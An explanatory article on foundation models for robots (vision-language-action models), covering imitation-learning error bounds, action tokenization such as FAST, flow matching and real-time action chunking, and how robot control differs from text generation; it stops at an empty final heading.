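# Foundation models for robots and how they differ from large language models

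## What a foundation model for robots is

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A foundation model for robots, or embodied foundation model, takes in camera images, readings from the robot's own body and an instruction in ordinary words, and outputs commands that move the robot. With some adaptation, one model can control many robots on many tasks.

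Robots worked for decades without foundation models. In the classical method, described in *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and designs a controller around it. This works well in predictable surroundings, but someone has to reprogram the robot when they change. Factories avoid this by keeping the surroundings fixed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a welding robot, whose builders design the workspace along with the machine so that little unexpected happens there. Home kitchens are less predictable, because the cups differ from house to house, the sink may be full, and people move the chairs. The hope behind embodied foundation models is that a network trained on enough varied data will work in a kitchen that nobody prepared for it, much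 as language models answer questions that were not in their training data.

### Language models, with and without pictures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "she rinsed the cup in the", the token "sink" gets a high probability and "piano" a very low one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

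p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In training, the network processes real text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Developers call this first, long stage pretraining. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Lee (2026) recalls in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that GPT-3 mattered to researchers because a single model could translate or answer trivia questions without separate training for either.

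After the initial training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. This adjusts the same parameters for a particular use. OpenAI needed two more years to work out how to turn the raw GPT-3 into something like ChatGPT. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This was first a way of using models and later also a way of training them. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the steps can change the answer.

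A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. An encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers, in the same format that the network uses for text tokens. The network then processes patches and words together. From images paired with text, it learns which patches go with "mug" or "left of the stove". A VLM can report that a photograph shows a cup beside a sink, but that is not enough to move the cup. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognizing a new cup does not determine how to grip it.

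### What a robot policy receives and sends

Roboticists call the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next a policy, and write it π. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the common form for a robot that follows instructions:

π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = (Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ) and Aₜ = (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …)

At time t, the observation o contains the images I from one or more cameras, the instruction ℓ, and the robot's proprioception q. Proprioception means measurements of the robot's own body: the angle of each joint, often its speed, and how far the gripper is open. The output A is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the model predicts in one pass. The vertical bar has the same meaning as in the language model's formula. A robot can usually reach for a cup in several sensible ways, such as from the left or from above, and the policy assigns probabilities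 to them.

Each action is a list of numbers. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, the list might have eight entries: seven target angles and one gripper opening. The robot needs a new list at a steady rate, called its control frequency and measured in hertz (times per second). Other parts of the robot run at different rates. In a drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, the 3D map updates about twice a second, the planner runs at 10 hertz, object detection at 30 and the flight controller at 200. Kadam and Parsa note that learned policies that compute at a few hertz must still move a robot smoothly at tens of hertz, and predicting a chunk of actions at a time helps make up the difference.

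The meaning of the numbers depends on the embodiment, the particular robot body with its joints, sensors and way of taking commands. Google DeepMind runs its current model on two very different bodies, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The humanoid Apollo 2 has a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), while the Franka Duo has two-fingered grippers. "Pick up the cup" is the same sentence for both robots, but the commands that carry it out differ in length. A language model doesn't have this problem, because a sentence is the same string of tokens on a phone and in a data center.

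Most of these policies start from imitation learning. A person performs a task with the robot while a computer continuously records the sensor readings and the commands sent to the robot. Training then adjusts the network until it predicts the recorded command from the recorded observation. This closely resembles next-token prediction, because in both cases the network learns to continue something that people did. But the text used to train language models was already on the internet, whereas someone has to produce each robot demonstration on purpose, usually by teleoperation. This means steering the robot remotely, for instance by moving a matching pair of arms that the robot copies. Kadam and Parsa put the training data of π0, an influential model of 2024, at about 10,000 hours of teleoperated movement. That is roughly five years of full-time work for one operator.

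### From SayCan to π0

Language models were first used in robotics to support older software. From 2018 to 2021, the first phase that Psiris and colleagues distinguish, researchers used ready-made language and vision models to identify objects or translate a spoken request into a goal, and a hand-built controller moved the robot. SayCan, which Google researchers published in 2022, used a language model to choose what the robot did next from a fixed menu of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. The language model scored how well each skill's description fitted as the next step toward the request, and a second learned function estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot stood. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two. PaLM-E, a Google model of March 2023 with 562 billion parameters, fed camera images and other sensor readings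 directly into the language model. The model could then use the robot's surroundings in its planning, but other policies still controlled the movement.

Google also developed RT-1, a small network of 35 million parameters that produced movement commands directly, in December 2022. It trained RT-1 on about 130,000 recorded episodes from 13 robots of a single type, and found by leaving out parts of the data that variety mattered more than volume.

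RT-2 combined the two lines of work in July 2023. Google wrote each robot action as a short string of tokens, with every dimension of the movement rounded to one of 256 values, and fine-tuned existing vision-language models on robot recordings and web data together. The models then produced movements by the same next-token prediction they used to answer questions about pictures, and they could act on some concepts that appeared only in the web data. Kadam and Parsa trace the term vision-language-action model (VLA) to this work. A VLA is a vision-language model trained further to output robot actions. Lee calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. The comparison is fair for the method but less so for the data, because RT-2 was trained on a tiny fraction as much as GPT-3.

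Researchers next worked on sharing data and models. In 2023, Open X-Embodiment pooled more than a million recorded trajectories from 21 institutions and 22 embodiments in one format. A team led from Stanford used 970,000 of those trajectories to train OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, and made it free to download in June 2024. OpenVLA outperformed a much larger version of RT-2. In October 2024, the startup Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which replaced action tokens with continuous movement. A smaller network attached to the vision-language model generates up to 50 commands a second by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action chunk in a few steps.

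### The leading models in late 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, and Parada (2026) describes it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable VLA. Gasgoo reports that it sorted metal brackets into containers with a 96% success rate in trials on Mercedes-Benz production lines, though the project is still a proof of concept. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 learned to fold clothes on much smaller hardware, then did so on two industrial arms for which it had no folding demonstrations, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Chinese models include the openly available Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which Xiaomi (2026) pretrained on 100,000 hours of manipulation recorded without a robot, then trained further with real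 robots. Kadam and Parsa also list LingBot-VLA, which had about 20,000 hours of pretraining data, and Qwen-VLA, which handles both manipulation and navigation. A newer family, world-action models (WAMs), predicts future camera images as well as actions. It includes DYNA-2, which Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained on over a million hours of first-person human video, and Dream-1, which can run two-armed robots absent from its training data, according to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026). Nearly all of these results come from the developers themselves, on tasks they chose, so they can't be used to rank the models.

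### One cycle, from image to motor

A robot might have one seven-joint arm, a gripper and two cameras, one above the counter and one on the wrist. Someone types "put the cup in the sink", and software splits the sentence into a handful of tokens. The encoder converts the two camera images into perhaps several hundred vectors, and sensors in the arm measure the seven joint angles and the opening of the gripper. The model takes all of this as input together. It probably has between three and seven billion parameters, as most recent VLAs do by Kadam and Parsa's count, which is a few percent of GPT-3's total.

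Some models first write a subtask, a short text naming the next step, such as "pick up the cup", while others generate movements directly. Google DeepMind uses a separate model for planning, which observes the room, works out the steps, passes them to the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done, as Parada explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). In every case, the next output is an action chunk. If the robot takes 50 commands a second and the chunk holds 50 actions of eight numbers each, one pass of the model produces 400 numbers. These describe one second of movement, such as the arm swinging toward the cup while the gripper opens.

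A controller, which is conventional software that runs much faster than the model, then carries out the actions. It compares each joint's target angle in the first of the 50 actions with the measured angle and sets the motor currents to reduce the difference. A fiftieth of a second later, it moves on to the second action. As the arm moves, the cameras record a different scene, and the model computes another chunk from the new images, often before the old one has run out. A ten-second task requires at least ten of these cycles.

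Any part of the cycle can fail, and it may be hard to tell which part did. Gao and colleagues imagine a robot on a similar errand whose gripper closes without securing the cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been wrong for that cup, or the command may have come too late. The joint sensors give much the same readings in all three cases, and a closed gripper does not prove that the robot missed the cup. The best models are still far from reliable at simple handling of cups. In Google DeepMind's own tests, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 75% of the time at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, against 29% for the earlier model. At sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush, it succeeded 52% of the time, up from zero.

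Researchers disagree about what should be at the center of this cycle. Some train a vision-language model to act, as Google did with RT-2. Others start from a model that predicts video. A third group would keep the planner and the motor controller as separate systems. Some researchers doubt that learning from ever more data will be enough, whichever model is used as the starting point.

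## How controlling a robot differs from producing text

Language models and robot policies learn in much the same way, but their tasks differ more. A chatbot writes text for someone to read, while a robot's movements change what its cameras record a moment later. The table also includes language-model agents, which use software tools over many steps, for example to find and fix a bug. These agents share several of the robot's difficulties, so a comparison with them shows more clearly than one with chatbots what is specific to robots.

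| | Chatbot | Language-model agent | Robot policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Tokens from a fixed list | Tokens, some of them commands to software | Continuous quantities, such as joint angles |
| While the model computes | The reader waits | Most software waits | Objects keep moving |
| Effect of a mistake on later input | It stays in the text | It stays in the text and may change files | It changes the scene and the robot's position |
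| Interface | The same tokens everywhere | Different tools, usually with written instructions | Different joints, sensors and commands on each body |
| Hidden information | Whatever the user left out | Files the agent has not opened | Weight, friction, contact, anything out of view |
| Undoing an error | Write a correction | Often possible from a saved copy | Often impossible |
| Existing records to learn from | The web's text | Code, manuals, some records of people's work | Very few recorded commands |

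A camera image gives a robot only part of the information it needs. As Gao and colleagues note, a picture of a cup shows its shape but may not show how heavy or slippery it is, or whether the fingers are touching it. The robot can learn more by acting, since a small push reveals how an object responds to force, but a reaching arm can also block the camera's view. Objects can also move while the model is computing. A cup that slips from the gripper falls five centimeters in a tenth of a second, before a model that runs at a few hertz has finished one pass. Each attempt also takes time and energy, and often a person has to put the objects back. A failed attempt may break something or leave the robot in a position from which its original plan no longer works.

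The last row of the table is about training data. Text on the web is already in the form a language model has to produce, whereas a person washing a cup leaves no record of joint angles or forces. A video shows the person's hands but doesn't contain commands a robot could execute. Kadam and Parsa describe the datasets traditionally used in robot learning as several orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models. Robot models have also been worse at combining what they learned. According to *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), language models can combine abilities from their training data to solve new problems, while earlier VLAs often struggled to carry out even the instructions in their training data without further fine-tuning.

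### How small errors add up

Imitation learning suffers from compounding error. The demonstrations contain only situations that the expert encountered. When the learned policy controls the robot, a small mistake puts the arm in a slightly different situation, where the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the arm moves further from what the demonstrations covered. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

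The exact statement needs a few definitions. A task lasts T steps, and at each step the robot pays a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the arm is somewhere it should not be. J is the expected total cost. The expert's policy is π\*, and π is the learned one. The error rate ε is the probability, averaged over the T steps, that π chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert reached. Then:

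J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The derivation is short. Suppose that the expert and the learned policy each carry out the task under identical conditions. They stay together until the first step at which they choose differently. Let εₜ be the probability that they differ at step t of the expert's run. The probability that their first disagreement comes at step t is then at most εₜ. Nothing in the demonstrations limits what the learned policy does after that, so it may pay the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives:

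extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T · Tε = T²ε

The task length T appears twice because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil.

A robot that receives 50 commands a second takes 500 steps in a ten-second task. If its policy errs on one command in 10,000, the bound allows the equivalent of 25 extra completely bad steps. This rises to 100 for a 20-second task and 900 for a one-minute task, which has 3,000 steps. The bound is somewhat pessimistic. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers from its first one, the expected numbers of bad steps in the three tasks are about 12, 48 and 408. If each mistake spoiled only a single step, they would be 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3.

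Recovery from mistakes therefore matters a great deal. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved that the learned policy does worse than the expert by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to this gap if the expert takes over right afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to T, but u is large for a mistake such as dropping a glass. Their bound also measures ε differently, in the situations that the learned policy itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations do not cover. Their method, DAgger, collects the missing data by running the learned policy and having the expert mark the right action for each situation. The developers then add these examples to the training data and train again. The method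 worked well in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

Nothing in the derivation of T²ε is specific to robots. Ross and colleagues show that the bound is tight partly with an example from sequence prediction, where a program predicts each item from the previous one. The previous item is always correct during training, but in use it is the program's own last prediction. With an error rate of one in 10,000, their formula gives about 47 expected mistakes over 1,000 items, while the program would average only 0.1 if it were always given the correct previous item. A language model writes text under the same conditions, so the squared growth in mistakes can't be what distinguishes producing text from controlling a robot.

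### Imitation when actions come from a fixed list

Language models nevertheless write long texts without falling apart, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a possible reason. They study imitation with the log loss, the standard training objective of language models. For every recorded action, training adds up log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to that action, and tries to make the total small. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

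shortfall ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The shortfall is the expected reward that the learned policy loses compared with the expert. R is the largest total reward that one run can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of different policies that training could choose from. The task length, T, doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ of 1%. The learned policy then succeeds at most 1.5 percentage points less often than the expert, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, and the paper has versions of the bound for infinite sets. If the robot can earn reward at every step, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

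The proof considers whole runs. The learned policy either matches the expert throughout a run or deviates somewhere, and a run with a deviation loses at most R. The probability of a deviation is the same whether the expert or the learned policy is in control, because their runs are identical until the first deviation. Data from the expert's runs is therefore enough to estimate it. The log loss suits this argument because its sum over the steps of a demonstration measures the probability of the whole run. The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which assumes a per-step error rate and covers the worst policy with that rate. Foster and colleagues instead start from a number of demonstrations and ask how well a policy fitted to them must perform.

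The result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit robots poorly. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as language models and VLAs do; otherwise a factor of T comes back. If the expert varies between runs, as people do, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with T² when there is reward at every step. The most doubtful assumption for a robot is that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that this often fails because robots and people differ in their senses and bodies. A person steering a gripper may notice from the side that a cup is slipping, but a policy that has only the wrist camera can't copy the reaction. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and Espinosa-Dice and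 colleagues argue that the learner has to interact with its surroundings to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance.

Foster and colleagues' experiments don't show a clear split between text and motion. In Walker2d, a simulated walking figure with six continuous controls, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same as runs grew from 50 to 500 steps. In an Atari game it fell slightly. It grew with length in their one text-like task, in which a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert. Walker2d is an easy case for a robot, because the imitator received exact measurements instead of camera images, and its network had the same design as the expert's, so a perfect copy was possible.

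### Why continuous actions can be worse

The bound of Foster and colleagues is useful only if the learned policy can choose exactly the expert's action nearly every time. A policy can do this with tokens, but with joint angles the expert might command 41.307 degrees and the policy 41.306. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that more data doesn't solve this problem. From n perfect samples of a function that never changes too steeply, a learner can get within about 1/n of the function's values, but in the worst case it still misses the exact value every time. Rounding actions to a fixed list, as RT-2 did with its 256 values per dimension, makes exact matches possible but adds a rounding error. For a joint that turns through 180 degrees, the values are about 0.7 degrees apart. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that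 these rounding errors can also grow exponentially.

Their main theorem is about machines that look harmless. The next state of the machine depends on its present state and the command, but the learner doesn't know how. It has n demonstrations from a smooth, deterministic expert and can't try anything out. The machine is also stable: any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. They show that for some machines of this type, a policy can be very accurate on the demonstrations, with an error of order εₙ, and yet every "simple" policy will, in the worst case, have an error in use of at least

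C · min(1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²))

A simple policy is smooth, looks only at the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. C is a constant, and L and M describe how steeply and how sharply the policy may change. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 11 after 50 steps and 132 after 100, and the growth stops only at the cap on the right. This growth occurs however the learner uses the demonstrations.

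The proof uses two machines, and no one can tell from the demonstrations which machine produced them. In one direction of movement the expert never makes an error, so the recordings don't show how to correct one. Let e be a small error in that direction. The policy copies everything the expert was recorded doing and responds to the error with a correction of a times e, where a has to be guessed. For one choice of the paper's parameters, the error at the next step is (1.4 + a)e on machine 1 and (a − 0.9)e on machine 2. The expert uses a = −1.4 on machine 1 and a = 0.9 on machine 2. Each value removes the error in one step on its own machine and more than doubles it on the other. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, the error grows by 15% per step on both machines, so an error of a tenth of a millimeter becomes about 11 centimeters after 50 steps. Sending no commands would have been safe, because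 both machines settle down by themselves, but it would not have imitated the expert.

If the machine isn't stable on its own, like a robot balancing on two legs, the error can grow as 2ᵀ until it reaches a fixed cap. No policy learned from demonstrations alone can prevent this, even one that uses its full history of observations. The theorem applies only when the state has enough dimensions, but the number needed rises only slowly with the length of the task.

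These are worst cases constructed for the proof, and the figure of 1.05 wasn't measured on a real robot. Simchowitz and colleagues also show ways to avoid the problem when the machine is stable. They trained several policies on a simulated machine like the one in the proof. Ordinary imitation got worse in use even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise much as flow matching does, performed better. Policies that carried out chunks of several actions without observing the state in between did better still, and their errors didn't grow exponentially. The researchers attribute this to the machine's stability, since the policy doesn't react to its own error during a chunk and the machine has time to damp it. Random commands performed better than all the learned policies, which shows how artificial the example is.

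Better data can help too. With plain imitation, the errors grow at most in proportion to the number of steps if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, for instance because someone added small disturbances while recording. This holds even for machines that are unstable on their own, as long as the expert keeps them stable.

Current robot models use some of these remedies. Kadam and Parsa report that action chunks are now standard in VLAs for manipulation, partly because they reduce compounding error, though most navigation models still predict one step at a time. Developers usually justify diffusion and flow matching as ways to represent several good motions without averaging them. The results of Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these methods may help even when the expert does the task in only one way.

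### Differences of kind and of degree

Errors compound in both robots and language models, but faster in robots. A language-model agent that repairs software also reads its own earlier output at every step and can build on a wrong assumption for hours. If either system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it completes a thousand-step task 37% of the time. A robot that executes 50 commands a second takes those thousand steps in 20 seconds. Executing actions in chunks narrows the gap, because a robot that carries out 50 actions per decision makes only 20 decisions in that time.

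Software agents also face hidden information and irreversible errors, but to a much lesser degree than robots. An agent doesn't know what is in a file until it opens it, but then it has the exact contents, while a robot that touches a cup gets only a noisy estimate of its weight. An agent can send an email that it can't take back, but its developers can usually let it work on a copy of the software and discard the copy if something goes wrong, which isn't possible with a physical kitchen. Some agents also face time pressure because they deal with live markets or websites that change while they compute, but most of agents' work can wait, while a robot has to react to a falling cup before it lands.

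Differences between robot bodies are harder to classify. Software tools also differ, but an agent can read the instructions for a new tool in the language it was trained on. A manual might give a new arm's length and joint limits, but it would not describe how the arm behaves when it presses a sponge against a plate. However, π0.7 folded clothes on arms for which it had no folding demonstrations, so at least some of what a model learns on one body carries over to another.

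Continuous action is the best argument that controlling a robot differs in kind from producing text. A policy can match a token exactly, which the guarantee proved by Foster and colleagues requires, but it can only approximate a joint angle. Simchowitz and colleagues show that approximation may not be enough, however well the policy fits the demonstrations. How much this matters in practice is less certain. Errors did not grow in Walker2d, which has continuous actions, and predicting actions in chunks or using more varied demonstrations removes the exponential growth in many of the cases where theory allows it. The problem is probably serious for some tasks, such as those involving balance or delicate contact, and minor for tasks in which the robot can try again.

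Robot models lack a full archive of the behavior they are supposed to learn, but so do language-model agents, since few people have recorded every step of their work on a computer. The missing archive is therefore a weaker reason to think that controlling a robot differs in kind from producing text. Agents still start with a large amount of code and text in the same form as their own actions, while robot models have no equivalent for motor commands. Developers can also let an agent practice on thousands of copies of a program at once and use automatic tests to mark many of the attempts. A robot needs a real machine or a realistic enough simulation for each attempt, and often a person to judge the result.

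## How a model turns its output into motion

A robot needs numbers such as joint angles, but a vision-language model outputs tokens. Developers either represent movements as tokens or add a part to the model that generates continuous numbers. Their choice affects how long training takes and how quickly the robot can react. With either method, the robot has to do something while the model computes.

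### Movements as tokens

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) represents each action as eight whole numbers: one for ending the task, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. The range of each continuous quantity is divided into 256 equal bins, and the number identifies the bin. Suppose the gripper can move at most 10 centimeters to either side in one action. Each bin is then about 0.8 millimeters wide, and a movement of 3 centimeters falls into bin 166, counting from 0. To move the gripper, software converts 166 back into the middle of that bin, 3.01 centimeters.

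RT-2 adapted two vision-language models to output robot actions as tokens, without adding new parts to the network. One model already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other, RT-2 reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to represent actions. While the model controls the robot, the program lets it output only action tokens, not words. The main weakness was speed. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and produced one to three actions a second, while a version with five billion parameters produced about five.

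Delicate work needs a much higher rate, and at that rate the bins cause a second problem. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of folding shirts with two arms. Each action has 14 numbers and the robot takes 50 actions a second, so one second of movement takes 700 tokens. These are slow to generate and hard to learn from. A joint that moves smoothly hardly changes position in a fiftieth of a second, so a model can predict most tokens correctly by copying the previous action. It then gets a low training loss without having learned where the arm should go.

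Pertsch and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model that had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They kept the curves the same but increased the sampling from 25 to 800 values per curve. The model's error rose steeply, and eventually it just repeated the first value.

Their remedy, FAST, compresses a whole chunk before turning it into tokens. It first rescales each dimension of the movement so that nearly all values in the training data lie between −1 and 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images. For a chunk of H values a₀, a₁, … of one joint, the transform computes

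Cₖ = sₖ · Σₕ aₕ cos(πk(h + ½)/H)

where sₖ is a fixed scaling factor. C₀ is proportional to the average of the values, C₁ measures a slow drift in one direction, and the later coefficients measure faster and faster wiggles. A smooth movement has almost no fast wiggles, so most of its coefficients are close to zero. FAST multiplies them all by 10 and rounds them to whole numbers. If a joint moves through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the result is 5, −2, 0, 0. Reversing the calculation gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, which is slightly off because of the rounding.

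FAST then puts the coefficients of all joints in one row, starting with those for the slowest changes, so that the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before its details. The last step is byte-pair encoding, which is also used to build the vocabularies of language models. It replaces combinations of numbers that often occur together, such as long runs of zeros, with single tokens. One second of shirt folding shrinks from 700 tokens to 53. For a robot with one arm and only five actions a second, the count falls only from 35 to 20. At the higher rates, FAST needs roughly 30 tokens per arm per second, however often the robot takes commands. Policies trained on FAST tokens learned to clear a table at 20 hertz and fold shirts at 50, while policies trained on plain bins made no progress on either task.

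### Why the average of two good movements can fail

The most direct way to produce continuous actions is regression. The network outputs the action values, and training reduces their squared difference from the recorded values. This can fail when a task has more than one good solution.

If a jar stands between the gripper and the cup, the operator might steer 10 centimeters to the left of it in half of the demonstrations and 10 centimeters to the right in the other half. A network that always predicts "10 to the left" has a squared error of 0 on half of the demonstrations and 400 on the rest, which averages 200. If it always predicts "straight ahead", the error is 100 every time. Training therefore favors driving into the jar. More demonstrations don't help, because their average stays the same. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026)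 states the general rule that the best prediction under squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions, which may be an action that nobody demonstrated.

A token model can avoid this by giving a probability of about 50% each to the bins for "left" and "right", and almost none to the bins between them, then picking one. Flow matching does something similar with continuous numbers.

### Flow matching, step by step

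In training, a program takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk z of the same size filled with random noise. It mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)z

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. τ measures only the progress of generation and has nothing to do with the robot's clock. As τ increases, the mixture moves in the direction A − z. The network v receives the mixture, τ and the observation o, and learns to predict this direction. The loss, averaged over demonstrations, noise and values of τ, is

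L = E ‖v(x(τ), τ, o) − (A − z)‖²

To produce a movement, the program starts from fresh noise at τ = 0 and follows the predicted direction in n small steps:

x(τ + 1/n) = x(τ) + (1/n) · v(x(τ), τ, o)

The loss is again a squared error, so the network predicts an average, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the current mixture, and there are fewer of these at each step. In a simplified version of the jar example, the action is a single number, +10 for left and −10 for right, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A perfectly trained network that starts from a noise value of 0.5 and takes ten steps moves first to 0.45, because at τ = 0 both routes are equally likely and the average action is 0. The next values are 0.96, 2.1 and 3.2. By then the mixture is very unlikely to have come from a demonstration that went right, and the remaining steps lead straight to +10.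 A start at −0.5 ends at −10. The random starting point determines which way the arm goes, and the arm avoids the jar either way.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used this method with ten steps and chunks of 50 actions. It added a 300-million-parameter action expert to a three-billion-parameter vision-language model. The large model processes the images and the instruction once, and only the action expert runs at every step. On a consumer graphics card, encoding three images took 14 milliseconds, processing the whole observation took 32 and running all ten steps took 27, for a total of 73 milliseconds.

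### Acting while the model computes

At 50 hertz, a model that predicted one action at a time would have only 20 milliseconds for each. A model that predicts actions in chunks can compute the next chunk while the robot moves, so it has until the queued actions run out, according to *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026). Four queued actions last 80 milliseconds, which is enough for π0. However, committing the robot to more actions delays its response to new images, as *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) notes.

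Many systems stop the robot after each chunk and wait for the next one. This wastes time, and the repeated stops make the arm move differently from the demonstrations. If the robot keeps moving instead, the new chunk may not fit the old one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives an example in which the old chunk passes above another obstacle and the new one passes below it. Switching abruptly halfway would jerk the arm. Blending the two chunks reduces the jerk but produces poor actions, for the same reason that averaging the demonstrations did. The developers of π0 tried blending overlapping chunks and found that it hurt performance.

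Black, Galliker and Levine proposed real-time chunking. Let d be the delay, the number of control steps that pass while the model computes. By the time the new chunk arrives, the moment for its first d actions has passed. The program therefore fixes these to the actions that the robot is executing from the old chunk, and generates the rest to match them, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. At each flow-matching step, a correction pulls the new chunk toward the old one. The pull is strongest for the first d actions, weakens over the rest of the overlap and is zero beyond the end of the old chunk, so new images can still change the later actions. If H is the length of a chunk and s the number of actions executed from each, the method requires

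d ≤ s ≤ H − d

A real two-armed robot made the same movement in about 20% less time than it did with pauses, and it could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

But the correction slows the model. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports that it increases the computing time of π0.5, the successor of π0, by a factor of 1.79, from 150 to about 270 milliseconds. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues moved this work into training. They simulated delays of 0 to 12 control steps, or up to 240 milliseconds at 50 hertz, so that the model learned to continue from actions the robot was already committed to.

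π0.7 predicts 50 actions at a time in five flow-matching steps, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before the program switches to a newer chunk. The table shows what happens on a 50-hertz robot if every computation takes the full 240 milliseconds.

| | 15 actions executed | 25 actions executed |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the images used for successive chunks | 300 ms | 500 ms |
| Actions fixed by the previous chunk | 1–12 | 1–12 |
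| Actions the robot executes from the new chunk | 13–27 | 13–37 |
| Actions discarded | 28–50 | 38–50 |
| Age of the images when an action starts | 240–520 ms | 240–720 ms |
| Longest time before the robot can respond to a surprise | 540 ms | 740 ms |

The last row shows the worst case, in which something happens just after the cameras have taken the images for one chunk. The program has to wait for the next images and then for the model. A cup that falls from a kitchen counter reaches the floor in a little over 400 milliseconds, so in this case the robot would respond too late with either setting. The UR5e, one of the robots that Ai and colleagues used, runs at only 20 hertz, so the same 50 actions last two and a half seconds, and a delay of 240 milliseconds covers about five of them.

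*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such delays matter. It tested three VLAs on slowly moving objects in a simulator, all of which almost always succeeded when nothing moved. With targets moving at 10 centimeters a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the target moves one centimeter, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74% on another. Outdated images did the most harm in tasks that required precision, such as setting a bowl down on a moving plate, while pauses hurt tasks that required continuous motion.

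Computing the next chunk while the robot moves removes the pauses, but the robot acts on more recent images only if the model also runs more often. Suppose a computation takes two control steps of 50 milliseconds each. If the robot executes five actions per chunk, each action is based on an image that is 200 milliseconds old on average, whether or not the robot pauses. The average falls to 125 milliseconds if the model runs without a break, starting each computation as soon as the last one ends.

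### Tokens for training, flow matching for acting

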